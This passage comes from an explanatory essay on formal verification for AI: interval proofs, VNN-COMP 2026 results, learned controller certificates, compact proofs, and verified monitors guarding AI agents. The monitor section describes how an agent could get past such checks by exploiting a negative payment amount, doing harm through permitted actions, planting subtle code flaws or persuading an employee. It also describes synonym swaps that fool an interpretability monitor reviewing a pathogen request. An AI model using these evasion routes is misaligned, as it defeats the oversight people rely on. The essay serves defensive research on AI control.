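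These guarantees assume that the translation into Lean and the solver are correct, and that PyTorch and the GPU kernel compute functions such as the exponential identically. Browne and colleagues also didn't aim for speed, which is the usual reason to write a GPU kernel. Fast versions often add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, so they would fail a test for exact equality. Volta doesn't model rounding directly, which presumably helps it accept such reordering but also means it can miss errors like the one above.

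A whole inference engine, the software that runs a network for its users, also has to share memory between many requests. It would be useful to prove that no user's text can affect another user's answer, a property similar to seL4's confidentiality. For access control, Amazon has proved properties of a Lean model of Cedar, its language for permission rules, and tests the model against the production code.

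Training code has exact specifications too. For example, it should compute the slope of the error correctly. But proving that it does wouldn't show that the trained network behaves well, because the network's behaviour also depends on the data.

### Why a trained network rarely has a specification

People train a network when they can't write down the function they want. Nobody can define, pixel by pixel, which images show a dog. For a chatbot, the requirement might be "give honest and harmless advice", which is even harder to turn into mathematics.

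Some small networks have exact requirements. A network that estimates how many database records match a query should not give a smaller estimate when the query covers more records. A network that predicts settings for a power grid should keep them within the limits of the grid's lines and generators.

For image classifiers, researchers usually prove local robustness, which means that no sufficiently small change to a particular image changes the network's answer. The proof doesn't require a formal definition of what the network recognizes, such as a dog. But it doesn't show that the answer is right, and it covers only images very close to the ones the researchers chose.

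### Proving robustness with intervals

A toy network with two neurons shows the method. It has two inputs, and a positive output y means "stop sign":

```
h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
y  = h₁ − h₂
```

For the input x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, the output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. To prove that small changes leave the answer the same, a verifier replaces each number with an interval and works forwards through the network:

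| | Inputs change by up to 0.1 | Inputs change by up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| x₂ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| h₁ | 1.3 to 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| h₂ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 to 1.1 |
| y | 0.6 to 1.4 | −0.2 to 2.1 |

The calculation in the first column proves that y is positive for all of the infinitely many inputs in that region. The second column doesn't show whether y is always positive, because the interval for y includes negative numbers. In fact, y can't reach −0.2. That would require h₁ to take its lowest value while h₂ took its highest, so x₁ would have to be 0.7 and 1.3 at the same time.

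The verifier can fix this by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.4. Otherwise h₂ is zero and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9. So y is positive in both cases, and the network is robust to the larger change too.

Each neuron whose state is uncertain can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no known method is fast on every instance. The best verifiers get tighter bounds than plain intervals give by tracking how neurons depend on the same inputs, and they split cases only where they have to.

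### Results and sizes in the 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 verifiers on 3,373 main-track problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two people created it in two months with Claude Code, so AI agents can evidently help build verifiers as well as write proofs.

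The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (learned numbers). α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it, some of which allowed only one pixel to change. Language models are transformers, a design that is harder to verify. The vision transformer test used two networks with about 70,000 parameters each, which their designers had deliberately kept shallow and narrow. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of that test's 200 properties.

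AI companies rarely publish the sizes of their best models, but the largest open models have a trillion parameters or more. That is over 7,000 times the size of VGG-16 and about 14 million times the size of those vision transformers.

Parameter count is only part of the problem. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has slightly fewer parameters than VGG-16. But in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) had to analyse it one layer at a time because verifiers can't yet handle a full language model.

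Training a network to be easy to verify can greatly reduce its accuracy. One such network in the competition correctly classified 57% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and a verifier could prove robustness for 35%. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these images correctly, but without a comparable guarantee.

The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample; α,β-CROWN did so once. A false proof is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. A verifier called ACT reported proofs of all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than the winner, but it also gave ten wrong results in other tests. The organisers of the vision-transformer test had removed the images with easy counterexamples, so a false proof there would be hard to detect.

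Developers can solve this as they did for proof assistants, by having the complicated program produce a proof that a small one checks. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first certified checker of this kind, which checks proofs from a verifier called Marabou. Each of Marabou's proofs is a tree of cases, with a way of adding up inequalities in each case to get a contradiction. In the toy network's first case, doubling x₂ ≥ 0.2 gives y ≥ 0.4, which contradicts any claim that y is negative.

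Such proofs can be very long, while a counterexample is a single input that anyone can run through the network. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) points out that short proofs may not always exist, and that if every true robustness property had one, this would settle a major open problem in computer science. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require checkable proofs.

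### Certificates for learned controllers

A network that controls a machine is more likely to have a meaningful specification, for example that a drone returns to level flight and never hits the ground. The proof has to cover the whole flight, so showing that the network is robust at one moment isn't enough.

Engineers can prove that a controller is stable or safe with a certificate, a function that assigns a number to each state of the machine. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) surveys the main types. A Lyapunov function is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. Suppose a drone is tilted by an angle e, and its controller reduces the tilt by at least 20% at every step. Then V = e² is a Lyapunov function, because each step reduces it to at most 0.8² = 0.64 of its previous value, and the drone must settle. A barrier function separates the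 states the machine can reach from the dangerous ones. It is negative at the start and positive in every dangerous state, and no step can take it from negative to positive.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) relates these functions to proofs about programs. A barrier function serves the same purpose as a loop invariant. In binary search, the range between `low` and `high` shrinks on every pass, much as the value of a Lyapunov function decreases as the system runs.

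Real machines rarely have a certificate as simple as e². Researchers therefore train a second network on simulated runs to act as the certificate, and a verifier then checks the certificate's conditions on every state in a region. Checking a certificate is much simpler than finding one, which may take a lot of trial and error. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, 2024) applied the same method to hardware designs, where it outperformed the best academic and commercial tools on a set of standard problems.

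The check is necessary because training can produce a false certificate. In one VNN-COMP test, on control tasks described by two to six numbers, the best verifiers proved six of the 12 learned certificates and refuted the other six. In another test, on a small drone, the two best verifiers settled all 80 problems. But the test's designers had replaced the drone's physics with a small network trained to imitate it, so the proofs are about that imitation. A certificate also needs equations for how the system changes, so the method can't be used on chatbots.

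### Compact proofs of what a network has learned

For tasks with an exact right answer, researchers can also try to prove how often a network gets it right. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for 151 tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A computer can establish the exact accuracy by trying all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, but this takes a lot of computing, and the amount grows very quickly with the length of the input. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible inputs of just ten tokens.

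A shorter proof needs an explanation of how the network works. These transformers give much more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and then copy the number that gets the most attention. A proof that uses this explanation can deal with many inputs together, but it has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
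|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's main parts separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computing than the first and still gives a useful guarantee. The third takes 16 times less computing than the second, but its guarantee is much weaker. Even well-understood networks contain small irregularities that look like noise. These mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof must also cover the cases where they don't. Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case errors grow quickly as they pass from one component to the next, and identified this as a key obstacle.

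Researchers then extended the method to other small networks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied a network that adds numbers in a cycle of 59, as a clock does in a cycle of 12. They found that each neuron in the network's middle layer acts like a thin rectangle under a curve, so together the neurons estimate an area. This let them derive a useful error bound without running the layer on every input.

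People had to work out each of these explanations by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate this step with a crosscoder, a second network that breaks the activity of many layers into simpler features. The paper tests this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The resulting bounds were useful within individual layers of one type but too loose to guarantee anything useful about the whole model. Two years of work have not produced a useful guarantee for a whole language model, even a very small one. Gross and Agrawal now verify ordinary software at Theorem.

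Even a good accuracy bound would not rule out attacks. A network that is provably right on 95% of inputs may fail on the other 5%, and an attacker can search for those inputs.

### Proving the monitor instead

Developers can also leave the network unproved and put verified code between it and the world. The gatekeeper in the guaranteed safe AI framework works this way. So would a limit on how much an AI agent may spend in a day:

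```
pay(payee, amount)
  if payee is approved and spent + amount <= 500
    then spent := spent + amount;  send the payment
    else refuse
```

The theorem that `spent` never exceeds 500 is too weak, although an agent could easily prove it for any network output if `spent` starts at zero. If the network outputs a payment of −1,000 and the bank ignores it, `spent` falls to −1,000, and the program then allows £1,500 in payments. The developers should require positive amounts and prove that the total of all payments sent stays within the limit. That theorem is still short enough for anyone to review and, like the one about the power grid, it would hold for any network.

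A monitor of this kind can't catch harm done through permitted actions. The agent could spend the £500 on useless goods from an approved supplier. A coding agent with permission to edit a project could plant a subtle flaw in it. The monitor also can't stop actions that bypass it, such as persuading an employee to make the payment.

Other monitors depend on information that may be wrong. A self-driving car might have a verified rule to brake whenever an obstacle is too close. If another network estimates the distance from camera images and overestimates it, the car may not brake in time, even though the rule has been verified. The monitor also needs a safe alternative to switch to. Refusing a payment is usually safe, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup controller needs a proof of its own.

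For text, developers often can't write the rule, so they use another learned system as the monitor. VNN-COMP includes small classifiers meant to screen questions to chatbots, for instance by recognising when someone asks whether they are talking to a machine. The properties to be proved require that rewording a sentence does not change the classifier's result. The best verifiers proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. Even the proved properties depend on a larger, unverified network that turns each sentence into numbers.

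Monitors that read a model's internal activity have a similar weakness. Ladner and Althoff tested tools that translate this activity into features people can understand. In their example, a safety reviewer sees features about growing a pathogen and blocks the request. When one word is replaced with a synonym, the features are about workplace culture and the reviewer allows the request. In the worst layer of GPT-2, the strongest features before and after a one-word replacement could overlap by only 27%. Special training reduced the provable error of one of these tools by about 90%, but the researchers could still guarantee the survival of only two or three of its 20 strongest features under such changes. They attribute much of this instability to GPT-2 itself, which is also sensitive to small changes in wording.

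### Where cheaper proofs would help

| Component | What people can specify | What a proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GPU kernels | same result as the original operation | whether the network's answer is any good |
| Sandboxes and access rules | what an agent can reach or change | harm through permitted actions |
| Small learned controllers | stability, staying out of dangerous states | whether the model of the machine is accurate |
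| Image classifiers | robustness near chosen images | whether the answer is right, and all other images |
| Language models | very little so far | honesty, judgement and most harmful behaviour |

Cheaper proofs should help most with the first two rows, where the specifications are fairly short and proof has been the main obstacle. Such proofs would make it harder for outsiders to steal a model and for an agent to escape its sandbox, which is valuable even if nobody can prove anything about the agent's intentions.

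Agents can help verify controllers and classifiers by building better verifiers, as Vibecheck shows, but the number of cases still grows with the size of the network. Agents might also find the explanations that compact proofs need. That would remove the manual work, but errors would still build up between layers.

Verified code could replace some small networks. For example, the competition includes networks that predict where a record is stored in a database, a task that has an exact right answer and that ordinary programs can also do. Language models can't be replaced this way because nobody knows how to write an ordinary program that does what they do.
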